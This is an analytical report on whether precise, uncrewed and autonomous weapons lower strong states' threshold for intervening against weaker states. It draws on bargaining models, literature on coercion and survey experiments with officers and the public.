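# Will precise autonomous force lower the threshold for intervention against weaker states?

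## The question and the terms it needs

Military intervention is one state's use of force in or against another. Since the 1990s a few strong states, led by the United States, have built up weapons that let them strike accurately while exposing few or none of their own people to harm: guided bombs, cruise missiles, and armed drones whose crews sit on another continent. They are beginning to add weapons that pick and attack targets on their own. For well over a decade, political scientists, lawyers and soldiers have disagreed about whether such weapons make strong states more willing to use force against weak ones.

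Precise autonomous force could lower the threshold for intervention by removing a domestic restraint. A weak opponent cannot defeat the attacker's army or bomb its cities in return, so the attacker is held back mostly by voters and legislators who do not want soldiers to die for something that matters little to them. That restraint disappears as the attacker's own losses approach zero. Singer (2012), in *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?*, wrote of "a technology that removes the last political barriers to war". On this view, politicians who will never have to send a condolence letter stop treating war as a weighty decision. Singer's best evidence compares a commando raid with drone strikes in the same country. One of President Obama's advisers called the 40-minute raid into Pakistan in 2011 the gutsiest presidential decision in recent history, while more than 300 drone strikes there since 2004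 had not led to a single vote in Congress. Singer supported most of those strikes but objected that nobody had to decide on them in public.

In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) start from Immanuel Kant's 1795 remark that citizens who must fight a war and pay for it will be very cautious about starting one. They read it as a description of people weighing what they would lose, who may well accept a war if they would lose little, whereas optimists about democracy have read it as a prediction of peace. They add that the public's tolerance for casualties is high in a war for national survival and low in a war of choice. Interventions against weak states are nearly always wars of choice, so a weapon that spares the attacker's soldiers should change the decision most in these cases.

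Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, apply the argument to autonomous weapons. They expect more wars of aggression against weaker opponents because fewer of the aggressor's people die, even if the weapons kill no more civilians than ordinary forces do. Better engineering makes this problem worse. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, an article on crisis diplomacy, similarly argues that autonomous weapons change little between states that can badly hurt each other but widen the gap where one side is far stronger. Both arguments are based on incentives and do not measure what governments have done.

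Reducing an attacker's expected losses can change a decision about intervention only if those losses were a large part of the case against acting. Cato Unbound, a debate forum of the Cato Institute in Washington, introduced an exchange on drones with the remark that the question can seem naïve, since political scientists hold that governments go to war on strategic grounds. This objection limits the claim that precise autonomous force lowers the threshold without refuting it, because any strategic calculation includes expected losses.

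### What a lower threshold would mean

The *threshold for intervention* is the smallest stake for which a government is willing to use force in or against another state. In the simplest case, a government values the stake at S, expects to secure it with probability p, and expects losses of C whatever the outcome. It acts when pS is greater than C, so its threshold is C/p. Halving the losses halves the threshold, and a weapon that also raises p lowers it further. A *weaker state* is one that cannot defeat the attacker's forces or strike the attacker's homeland on a comparable scale, though it may have other ways to inflict losses.

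Nobody can observe a threshold directly. Historians and statisticians see acts of force, but the number of these also depends on how many disputes come up and how much is at stake in them. If no dispute falls between the old threshold and the new one, the drop leads to no additional interventions. A count of strikes doesn't measure the threshold either, because 300 strikes may come from 300 decisions to intervene or from one.

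Writers on the subject often conflate three questions: whether governments use low-risk force more often, whether it gets them the political result they wanted, and whether it provokes *backlash*, meaning harmful consequences of the use of force itself, such as retaliation, recruitment by the enemy, hostile opinion or lost cooperation. A yes to one does not answer the others. Force can become more frequent and less successful at the same time, because a government that loses little by failing will try where its chances are poor. A campaign can also kill its intended targets while driving others to replace them. Singer, who argues that drones made force too easy to use, also blames the strikes in Pakistan for drawing Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in New York, into terrorism. This is a single sentence about one man's motives, so it cannot show how common the effect is. Backlash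 also restrains a government only if its leaders foresee it and expect to bear it, and they may not consider a reprisal that comes years later, under another president.

### Precision, remote control and autonomy

*Precise force* reliably hits a chosen person or object and does little damage around it. Force can be precise even when the target was wrongly chosen. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats reliability in selecting a target and accuracy in striking it as separate matters. If an attacker identifies the right target eight times in ten, a weapon that hits half the time will strike a wrongly chosen target in 10 attacks out of 100, and a weapon that hits 95 times in 100 will do so in 19. Better aim reduces harm to people nearby, but it makes a person targeted by mistake more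 likely to be killed.

A *remotely piloted drone* is an uncrewed aircraft whose weapons a distant human crew aims and releases. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) gives essentially this definition, and the ICRC's is nearly the same. In the ICRC's description, a person activates the weapon, its sensors register heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes when these match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular object, or the exact time and place of the strike.

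A weapon can be autonomous without AI. A landmine fits the ICRC's definition, although the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. AI gives drones the new ability to select a target that nobody determined in advance and to adapt to their surroundings, as the security analyst Jean-Marc Rickli explains in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026).

Human control over a weapon comes in degrees. Under the strictest control, a person approves each target or specific group of targets. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and academic writers speak of a "human in the loop". With a "human on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Under the loosest control, a person only launches the weapon. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches an area and attacks enemy radars whose positions were unknown before launch.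 The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers both the Harpy and weapons supervised by an operator, but not remotely piloted drones, however distant their crews.

How much control a person has over a weapon depends on orders as much as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final decision to engage. A commander could remove that requirement without modifying the drone.

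US policy does not fix the degree either. Contrary to common belief, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a human in the loop, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this standard still lacks a clear definition. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that even having a human approve each strike means much, because approval can amount to pressing a "go" button with little insight into what the system is doing or why.

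### Which uses of force count

Much of the low-risk force used in the past two decades has targeted armed groups inside weak states, not the states' governments. The Cairo Review's *Drone Wars* describes American drones killing people linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. Such strikes are still interventions, because one state uses force on another's territory and its leaders face the same domestic restraints before they act. Pakistan's government condemned the American strikes, and critics called them violations of sovereignty. The host's consent reduces the legal and diplomatic repercussions, but the attacker's leaders still have to justify the killings to their own voters. Consent is also hard for outsiders to establish, since a government can publicly condemn strikes it has privately permitted.

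Coercing the government of a weak state differs from killing militants. *Coercion* means getting a government to change its policy by threatening or inflicting harm while it could still choose to resist. *Compellence* is coercion that demands a change in what the target is doing, whereas deterrence demands that it not start. Both require the target to decide to give in. *Targeted killing*, a state's planned killing of a particular person outside any court process, requires no such decision, so its success doesn't show whether bombing would make a president resign or a ministry close a weapons programme. The drone campaigns are good evidence of how willingly governments use force but poor evidence of whether force changes other governments' policies.

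Any judgement about the threshold also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A low-risk strike *substitutes* when it replaces a riskier operation that would have happened anyway, and it *adds* when nothing would have happened without it. Only addition shows a lower threshold. Sauer and Schörnig describe addition when they warn that leaders may support missions they would have rejected if those missions were riskier. Singer's comparison also suggests addition, since it is hard to imagine any president ordering 300 commando raids into Pakistan. But the alternatives also included crewed aircraft and an offensive by Pakistan's own army, which might have taken the place of some of the strikes, and the total number of strikes doesn't show how many. A campaign can also shift from substitution to addition, as when drones first replace crewed aircraft and then keep striking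 for months after a government would have brought its pilots home.

Whether precise autonomous force saves lives depends largely on how it changes the number of conflicts and the deaths in each. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a rise in the first can outweigh a fall in the second. If each conflict killed half as many people but there were three times as many conflicts, total deaths would rise by half.

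### The costs that restrain an attacker

Six considerations can deter a strong state from intervening: its own casualties, financial cost, civilian deaths, retaliation, legal limits and damage to its reputation. Precision and the absence of a crew affect different ones.

Removing the crew lowers the attacker's casualties, almost to zero for the strike itself. It also means that losing an aircraft attracts less public attention. In June 2011, during NATO's air war in Libya, forces loyal to Muammar Gaddafi shot down an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, a Fire Scout, and by Singer's account the next day's newspapers did not report it. Precision protects the attacker's people only indirectly, by reducing the number of flights needed over defended territory.

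Precision reduces civilian deaths from stray weapons and large blasts. Removing the crew can also help. Sauer and Schörnig recall that NATO pilots over Yugoslavia stayed above a minimum height to avoid anti-aircraft fire and so bombed less accurately; a drone can fly lower, or wait hours for a better moment. Walsh and Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, expect drone strikes to be more popular than operations with ground troops because they spare both soldiers and civilians. They also observe that critics who feared drones would make leaders too willing to use force had relied largely on anecdote.

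It is unclear whether precise autonomous weapons would make intervention cheaper. A drone needs no life support, and its pilots cost less to train than fighter pilots. But Sauer and Schörnig cite an estimate that a single Predator or Reaper, the standard American armed drones of the time, can need as many as 170 people to launch, control and repair it and to handle its imagery. Autonomy could reduce that staff, and some newer aircraft cost less to buy than a Reaper. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report the manufacturer's figure of $2 million to $5 million for the XQ-58A Valkyrie. Precision saves money when one guided weapon replaces many unguided ones.

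Precision makes it easier to comply with the laws of war, which forbid attacks that fail to distinguish fighters from civilians or that do disproportionate harm. It doesn't change the rules on whether a state may use force on another's soil in the first place, which apply whatever the weapon. Under domestic law, removing the crew can matter a great deal. In 2011 the White House defended the Libyan campaign's lack of approval from Congress partly on the ground that it involved no serious threat of US casualties. Civilian deaths and breaches of sovereignty can both damage a state's reputation. Precision can reduce the outcry over deaths, but a strike without consent can still draw objections as a breach of sovereignty, even if it kills only its intended target.

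An attacker that uses precise, uncrewed weapons can still face retaliation, but the weapons may change who suffers it. An opponent who cannot reach the attacker's soldiers has reason to look for easier targets. Sauer and Schörnig expect some opponents to turn to terrorism, as do Simmons-Edler and colleagues. If democracies value their civilians' lives even more than their soldiers', as Sauer and Schörnig suppose, they would be worse off exchanging risk to soldiers for risk to civilians.

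### Why the evidence comes from older weapons

Hardly any state has yet used autonomous weapons to intervene in a weaker one. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with an operator who can step in. In mid-2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied it. The closest cases are poor examples of such an intervention. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, appeared in Libya's civil war, but its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously there. Russia uses its V2U drone against Ukraine, which has a large army and strikes back. The American military is still setting up a command for autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare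 Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 2027 as the target for its initial operating capability.

The evidence therefore has to come from older forms of low-risk force: air campaigns in which crews fly mostly out of reach, remotely piloted drones, and targeted killing. Like autonomous weapons, these keep the attacker's people safe, which is the feature the claim depends on. But a drone campaign needs crews and analysts to attend to every target, so it can grow only as fast as a government can train and pay them. Machines that select targets would loosen that limit and introduce their own targeting errors.

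Autonomy cannot reduce the attacker's losses much further where remote control has already brought them close to zero. In those cases, any additional effect on the threshold has to come through money, numbers, speed or lower public visibility. Ground war is different because no air campaign has removed the need for infantry to hold a town. Autonomous machines that could hold one would prevent casualties that drones have not prevented.

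## Formal models of cheaper force

A government intervenes when qV > C, where V is the value of the stake and q is the chance of getting the political result it wants. Its threshold is therefore V* = C/q. This is the previous section's rule in new notation. From here on, p stands for the chance of winning a war, which is different from q because a government can win a war without getting the result it wanted.

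Cheaper kinds of force tend to have a lower q, since aircraft cannot hold a town or run a ministry. Suppose an invasion costs 10 and succeeds half the time, while a campaign of remote strikes costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten. The cost falls by nine-tenths, but the threshold only halves, from 20 to 10. If the strikes succeeded one time in twenty, the threshold would stay at 20.

A government that acquires the strikes can still invade, so it compares the two options. If the stakes are V, strikes are worth 0.1V − 1 to it and an invasion is worth 0.5V − 10. It does nothing when the stakes are below 10. Between 10 and 20 it strikes where it used to do nothing (addition), and nine out of ten of these added interventions fail. Between 20 and 22.5 it strikes where it used to invade (substitution), and above 22.5 it still invades.

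This calculation leaves out the weaker state's response. In practice, a weaker state sees the threat coming and may concede, and a strong state that expects this can adjust its demands.

### Bargaining under the threat of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both sides could avoid the costs of war by agreeing in advance on whatever settlement it would bring. He imagines two people dividing $100, each of whom can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If one player's cost drops to $2, fighting is worth $48 to that player, but both still prefer any split that gives that player between $48 and $70. A lower cost of fighting therefore doesn't explain war by itself, because something must also keep the two sides from reaching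 a bargain.

One such obstacle is that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them. In Fearon's model of this, an attacker demands a share x of something worth 1, and the target can only concede or fight. The attacker wins a war with probability p and bears a cost a, so war is worth p − a to the attacker and 1 − p − b to the target, where b is the target's cost. The attacker does not know b. In the simplest version, b is equally likely to be any value between 0 and B.

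The target concedes if what it keeps, 1 − x, is at least what it expects from war, which means that b must be at least x − p. Write d for x − p, the amount by which the demand exceeds the attacker's chance of winning. The target then fights with probability d/B, and the attacker can expect

(1 − d/B)(p + d) + (d/B)(p − a) = p + d − d(a + d)/B.

A larger d brings more if the target concedes but makes refusal more likely. The two effects balance when d = (B − a)/2, so the best demand is p + (B − a)/2 and the chance of war is (1 − a/B)/2.

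With p = 0.6 and B = 0.4, an attacker whose cost of force is 0.2 demands 0.70, and the chance of war is 0.25. If the cost falls to 0.02, the attacker demands 0.79 and the chance of war rises to 0.475. The attacker risks the bigger demand because it now loses little if the target refuses. Even if force cost nothing, the chance of war would rise only to 0.5, because the attacker would still prefer a concession to a fight.

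Costs in this model are relative to the stake, so a is C/V in the terms of the threshold rule. Fearon points out that a can be large even where neither side expects much damage, if there is little to win. When a is at least B, the attacker demands only p, every target accepts, and there is no risk of war. If B is 0.4, an attacker whose force costs 10 will risk war only over stakes above 25, while one whose force costs 1 will risk it over any stake above 2.5.

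Precise weapons can also change the target's costs. Suppose they make punishment so certain that every target government expects war to cost it at least 0.15. The attacker's best demand stays at 0.79, but now only targets with costs between 0.15 and 0.19 refuse it, and the chance of war falls to 0.16, which is lower than when force was expensive.

Surer punishment offsets the attacker's lower cost of war only if it reaches the governments that were previously best able to bear a war. If precise weapons add the same amount to every target's cost, each 0.01 added offsets a cut of 0.01 in the attacker's cost, and the chance of war returns to where it was. If they double every target's cost, that cost remains close to zero for a government that had almost nothing to fear. The attacker asks for more, and the chance of war rises slightly.

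| Attacker's cost | Target's possible costs | Best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.475 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 to 0.40 (higher minimum) | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 to 0.58 (0.18 added to all) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 0.80 (all doubled) | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | known exactly | 0.60 + b | 0 |

Better information can completely offset the effect of cheaper force. An attacker that knows b demands exactly p + b, the target concedes, and the attacker's own cost of fighting makes no difference. But b reflects how much the target government values the issue and how much it will endure, and an attacker can use drones to locate a minister far more easily than to learn either of these.

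Fewer wars need not leave the weaker state better off. In one example, fighting would cost one target 0.25 and another 0.15. When force is expensive for the intervener, both targets concede 0.70 and keep 0.30. When force becomes cheap, the first concedes 0.79 and keeps 0.21, a loss of 0.09. The second fights and can expect 0.25, a loss of 0.05. The state that concedes without fighting loses more than the one that goes to war, but its loss would not appear in a count of wars or strikes.

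Raising p, the attacker's chance of winning, from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.1 to its demand but, unlike a lower cost, leaves the chance of war unchanged. Against a very weak target, lowering the cost may have no effect because the attacker already demands everything. With p at 0.9, it does so when force costs 0.2, so cutting the cost to 0.02 changes neither the demand nor the chance of war, which stays at 0.25. Lowering the cost of force therefore makes the most difference against states that are weak but might still win, or against which a military victory might not settle the issue.

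The model behind these numbers assumes that the target cannot make a counteroffer, that the two sides can divide the stake, and that war is a single draw whose winner takes everything. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, warns that bargaining models are notoriously sensitive to rules like the one against counteroffers, although a well-known model with free haggling leads to the same first offer. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, find that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power.

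The assumption that matters most for intervention is that each state acts as a single decision-maker. Fearon sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, though he considers such leaders very important in practice. For them, a is only the part of the cost that reaches them personally. If voters never punished them for casualties, sparing soldiers would not lower a, and the argument about lost domestic restraint would not apply.

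### Whether a cheap threat is believed

The target can't prevent a miscalculation just by telling the attacker how much it would lose in a war. Every target, however much it would lose, wants the attacker to think it is ready to fight, so the attacker learns nothing from the statement. Fearon proves that announcements with no direct effect on either side's payoffs leave both the demand and the risk of war unchanged, provided the attacker doesn't choose its demands at random. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

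Attackers have the same difficulty. The target doesn't know how much the stake is worth to the attacker, and a government that would never fight gains by pretending that it would. The classic solution, associated with the economist Thomas Schelling, is to do something a bluffer would be unwilling to do. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, recalls his example of an army that burns the bridge behind it, and the thousands of American troops stationed in Cold War Germany because their deaths would have drawn the United States into a war. By this reasoning, drones are poor tools for coercion, since a government that risks only machines hasn't shown what it would sacrifice. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016) blames America's weak record in coercing small states on this failure to show a willingness to sacrifice.

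Sterbenz and Trager use the same threshold rule in *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. When the cost of war falls, the challenger is willing to fight over more issues, so fewer of its threats are bluffs. A signal only has to be costly in proportion to the war it threatens, so a low-cost gesture, such as moving autonomous weapons to the border, is then enough to convince the target.

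Sterbenz and Trager do not expect autonomous weapons to bring peace. A strong state that has them will find it disproportionate to station troops where they might die, so it will lose that way of showing it is serious. Private diplomacy will not fully replace it. A diplomatic demand is often believable because making it carries risks, such as a hostile coalition or a war, and a state with overwhelming power risks very little. Sterbenz and Trager expect strong states to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats, which they will sometimes have to fight to protect. They also expect these states to make threats over minor issues they used to ignore, and suggest that American involvement in Pakistan and Yemen may partly reflect this.

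Their argument holds only if the challenger can keep the war limited to its machines. They acknowledge that moving cheap weapons towards a nuclear power would prove almost nothing about a state's willingness to fight that power.

Zegart argues that cheap threats can be credible because a government could keep carrying them out. Sending troops shows that a government is willing to start a war, but wars have grown longer, and the target may reasonably expect the attacking country's public to tire of casualties. A government that says it can send drones all day at no risk to itself could plausibly keep doing so. In 2014 a Reaper cost about $12 million, a tenth of the price of a crewed F-22 fighter, while keeping one American service member in Afghanistan for a year cost an estimated $2.1 million. Her later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, adds that the certainty of precise punishment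 can change an adversary's psychology.

Zegart supported the later argument with a survey of 259 foreign military officers. According to Stanford, her employer, the survey ran from 2015 to 2017 among experienced officers attending the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. She concluded that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed and that drones offer new ways to show resolve. Officers are better informed than the students who often answer such surveys, but these officers were judging hypothetical threats, and a government whose survival is in question may judge differently. Her claim is also limited to future drones that can survive in defended airspace and to targets without armed drones of their own. If a target learned to shoot the drones down cheaply, punishment would no longer be certain and the attacker could not continue.

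Sechser's review of Chamberlain's book helps to reconcile the two camps. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, he asks why an adversary would doubt that the United States would use force if force were truly cheap, and answers that it is "not cheap enough". Air strikes have become cheap, but the long ground operations that could impose America's will on a stubborn government have not. In 2011 President Obama announced that the United States would not send ground troops to Libya, and Gaddafi had no reason to doubt it. Sechser also reclassifies three of the American threats in Chamberlain's small dataset and shows that the statistical evidence then disappears.

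The opening example shows how a cheap weapon can make a threat of strikes more believable and a threat of invasion less so. A government with both options strikes when the stake is worth between 10 and 22.5 to it and invades when it is worth more. The target can be nearly certain that the strikes will come. It can also infer from the choice of strikes that the stake is worth less than 22.5 to the attacker, and hence that no invasion will follow. If strikes alone, continued long enough, would hurt the target more than the concession, it gives in and Zegart's argument holds. If the target would yield only to avoid an invasion, it learns from a threat of drone strikes that it can hold out.

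### Why weak states refuse

Power makes refusal more likely in Sechser's model of coercion, because it makes the coercer greedier. The target is one of two kinds: a tough government, for which war is less costly, and one he calls weak, for which it is more so. Let their costs be 0.1 and 0.3, and let the attacker win with probability 0.6. The attacker can demand 0.7, which both will accept, or 0.9, which only the weak kind will accept. It chooses the larger demand if the chance that the target is tough lies below

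(0.3 − 0.1)/(a + 0.3).

This cut-off rises from 0.4 to 0.625 when the attacker's cost of force falls from 0.2 to 0.02, so the attacker gambles even on some targets that are more likely to be tough than not. If all initial beliefs about the target are equally likely, the overall chance that the threat fails is half the square of the cut-off, so that chance rises from 8 per cent to almost 20 per cent.

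Sechser then adds a possible second dispute. A weak government that concedes in the first reveals its weakness and will face a demand of 0.9 in the second. If it fights, it can pass for tough and face a demand of only 0.7, which saves it 0.2. If the second dispute counts half as much as the first, after allowing for the chance that it never happens, fighting is worth an extra 0.1, and the largest demand a weak government will accept drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

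Finland's refusal of Soviet demands in 1939 fits this reasoning. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base and a new border to protect Leningrad, and his negotiators kept asking whether the Finns might give up one island or another. Fearon stresses that the Finns didn't trust Stalin to stop there, especially because the islands would have strengthened his position in the next round. Finland fought and lost more territory than he had first demanded, and perhaps 127,000 Soviets died. Besides reputation, the Finns had a second reason to refuse, because a concession that shifts the military balance makes a weaker state less able to resist later, even if the attacker learns nothing new about its character.

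In the model in *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), a well-informed challenger foresees the target's fear of further demands and asks for less, so that fear alone does not cause war. The threat fails only when the target turns out to be tough. War over reputation also requires the challenger to underestimate how much the target values its reputation. Sechser argues that a challenger could compensate the target with side payments or smaller demands, but that military strength adds to the information problems that hinder such compensation.

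Cheap force plausibly strengthens the weaker state's fear that the attacker will come back, since an attacker that can act at little cost is likelier to do so. The fear would fade if the dispute were one of a kind or if the attacker could bind itself to stop. Strong states find that hard because greater power makes their threats more credible but their promises of restraint less so, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. Pauly likewise argues in *The Art of Coercion* that tougher threats are not enough. In Fearon's model, for example, a target with a cost of 0.2 would concede up to 0.80 if it were sure of being left alone afterwards, but only up to 0.74 if it saw a three-in-ten chance of suffering harm worth 0.2 anyway. An attacker whose drones stay overhead after the target complies may therefore have to settle for less, or fight.

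### Wars that cost one side little

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, applies the same bargaining theory to the fighting itself rather than to the threat of it. He argues in prose, without equations or data. Wars usually end when both sides have learned who would win and who cares more. Combat by machines reveals something about capability, but a government that loses only machines has not shown that it would sacrifice anything it values highly. The weaker side, which often cares more because it is fighting at home, avoids decisive battle and waits. Gartzke concludes that as governments risk less by fighting, conflict will become more frequent, last longer and settle less. He points to the 1991 bombing of Iraq, which did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait.

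Zegart and Gartzke both expect long campaigns but disagree about how the target will interpret them. Zegart thinks the ability to continue makes the threat persuasive, while Gartzke thinks continuing proves little about the attacker's commitment when it costs little. Who is right depends on why governments give in. If accumulated harm wears them down, the attacker's commitment hardly matters, but if they give in only when they expect worse to come, a cheap campaign can go on for years without result. Gartzke's reasoning would also fail where the machines were expensive relative to the stake, because losing them would then show commitment.

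Like Sauer and Schörnig, Gartzke expects opponents who cannot reach soldiers to look for other targets, and he lists leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians. Modest losses can be enough, as in 1993, when the Somali warlord Muhamed Farrah Aidid got President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu after 18 American soldiers died. Gartzke allows that some opponents will give up instead. He expects peace to break out in some places while strong states begin to use force in others they had considered marginal, so the effect on the total number of conflicts is less certain than his main conclusion suggests. His prediction of attacks on civilians requires an opponent that can reach them and is willing to kill them. It would fail if the intervening state had good defences at home or the opponent had purely local aims.

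Such attacks restore part of the lost restraint if they are likely and leaders take them into account. The strikes in the opening example cost 1 and succeed one time in ten, which gives a threshold of 10. A one-in-ten chance of a reprisal that costs the attacker 10 doubles the expected cost to 2. This returns the threshold to 20, its level when invasion was the only option.

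## Survey experiments and war games on the decision to use force

Lower losses reduce a government's threshold for using force only if the people who decide, or the voters they answer to, care about those losses. Experiments can test whether they do. In a survey experiment, researchers describe the same crisis to everyone but randomly change one detail, such as whether an aircraft has a crew, so that any systematic difference in the answers comes from that detail. The stakes are the same in every version, unlike in real strikes. In a war game, small teams discuss a crisis and draw up a plan while observers note their reasons, but the players don't face the consequences of their decisions.

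*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (RAND, 2026), a dissertation submitted to RAND's graduate school in 2023, combines a game-theoretic model with a study of public opinion. In the model, major powers confront each other over a third country, and autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success (a higher q in the threshold rule), reducing the economic cost of fighting (a lower C) or increasing its political benefits (a higher V). None of these effects is certain, and each would add only marginally to the incentives of America's competitors. The dissertation also examines Russians' support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Robotic technology made no significant difference to their support, while moral arguments had the most influence.

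The model and the opinion study are compatible, since a leader who expects to win with fewer losses can act even if public support doesn't rise. The study's statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out a small effect, and one scenario in one country is weak evidence. Experiments with Americans, most of them about remotely piloted drones, have usually found that removing the crew does affect public support for using force.

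### Starting an operation

Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, a Columbia University dissertation, found that military officers were much more willing to advise a raid by drone than one by a crewed bomber or special operations troops. In October 2018, 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges imagined themselves as planners at a regional command. In the scenario, a rival state had started developing chemical weapons and had threatened to use them on its neighbours. The United States planned to destroy the weapons factory, with a moderate likelihood of success and a 50 per cent chance that the rival would attack the American force. Eight per cent of the officers would have advised launching the raid with special operations troops, 31 per cent with a crewed bomber, and 63 per cent with a drone.

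Only 25 to 27 officers received each version of the question, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 15 to 52 per cent for the bomber and from 43 to 80 per cent for the drone. The officers' written reasons support the idea that risk to Americans made the difference. A third of those offered the drone mentioned the low risk to US forces, and nobody in the other two groups did. More than a third of those offered the drone still declined, some because they doubted that drones could destroy the factory or feared that a failed attack would provoke the use of the chemical weapons.

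One Air Force major who rejected the bomber suggested using a drone or a cruise missile. A cruise missile has no crew either, but Lin-Greenberg did not offer one as an option. The experiment therefore compares drones with riskier kinds of force and can't show how much drones lower the threshold for a government that already has cruise missiles.

When Lin-Greenberg put the same scenario to 303 members of the American public, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the effect disappeared. Sixty-one per cent would have launched the raid with troops, 52 per cent with a bomber and 57 per cent with drones, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Lin-Greenberg suspected that the question was unrealistic, because nobody asks ordinary citizens whether to launch an attack. A second experiment, with 1,609 Americans, therefore measured approval of the government's plan and varied the likelihood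 of success.

| Force used | Success unlikely: approve | Success unlikely: disapprove | Success likely: approve | Success likely: disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 72% | 53% | 28% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 69% | 61% | 22% |
| Drones | 40% | 51% | 77% | 12% |

Replacing ground troops with crewed aircraft added only 5 to 8 points to approval, while replacing crewed aircraft with drones added another 16 to 20. But the likelihood of success mattered about twice as much as removing the crew. Raising it from low to high added 37 to 41 points whatever the weapon, and more people approved of a ground raid likely to work than of a drone strike likely to fail. The threshold C/q behaves the same way.

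Respondents who wanted the United States to play an active role in foreign conflicts supported sending troops about as much as using drones. If leaders think the way respondents did, drones would influence cautious presidents more than presidents who were ready to intervene anyway.

*Prone to Drone*, Shelby's dissertation at Purdue University, reports a series of experiments that varied the amount and type of risk. Participants considered drones less risky than ground forces and therefore supported military force more. This agrees with the reasons Lin-Greenberg's respondents gave. However, comparing drones with ground troops overstates what drones add for a government that already has an air force.

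In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke distinguish the safety of a drone's crew from the drone's ability to single out a target and spare civilians. The polling company YouGov ran their experiments with American respondents. Separate chapters cover military casualties, civilian harm, the goal of the operation and moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when someone else bears the consequences. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones have had important but nuanced effects on support for force. They start from the American campaigns against militants, so their work bears less directly on attacks against governments.

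*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, by Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017), reports a survey about a dispute between states. In 2016 their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, surveyed 259 Americans and 263 Indians through Mechanical Turk. It also surveyed 656 people who knew more about military affairs, nearly half of whom had served in the armed forces. Participants imagined that their country, or a close ally, was in an important territorial dispute and that its military proposed sending aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50 per cent chance that the other side would shoot them down. All three groups were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, and the difference was largest among the American public.

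It is unclear how much less the public supported sending crewed aircraft than sending drones. Almost 52 per cent of the American public sample approved of sending drones, and the report gives a figure "10 percent" lower for crewed aircraft. With about 130 people in each half of the sample, a 10-point gap would not be statistically significant, yet Horowitz and colleagues call it significant. They also call a 27-point gap on another question "much smaller". Both statements would make sense if approval had dropped to 10 per cent rather than by 10 points, which would make the gap about 42 points. CNAS recruited the expert sample by email and social media, so the people who answered may have been unusually interested in drones.

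Lin-Greenberg also ran a war game in November 2017 with seven teams of national security practitioners, most of them military. Each team had to plan a reconnaissance flight along the border of a hostile country and could send a crewed MC-12 or an unarmed Predator drone with similar sensors. Six teams sent only the drone, and the seventh sent both. One naval officer advised, "Don't risk a life, send unmanned." This is evidence that drones replace crewed aircraft, but not that they lead to more missions, because no team could choose not to fly.

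### What happens when a drone is lost

Drones can make a government more willing to start an operation but less likely to escalate it, because concern for its own people affects both decisions. With no crew aboard, the government has less reason to hold the aircraft back or to retaliate if an enemy shoots it down.

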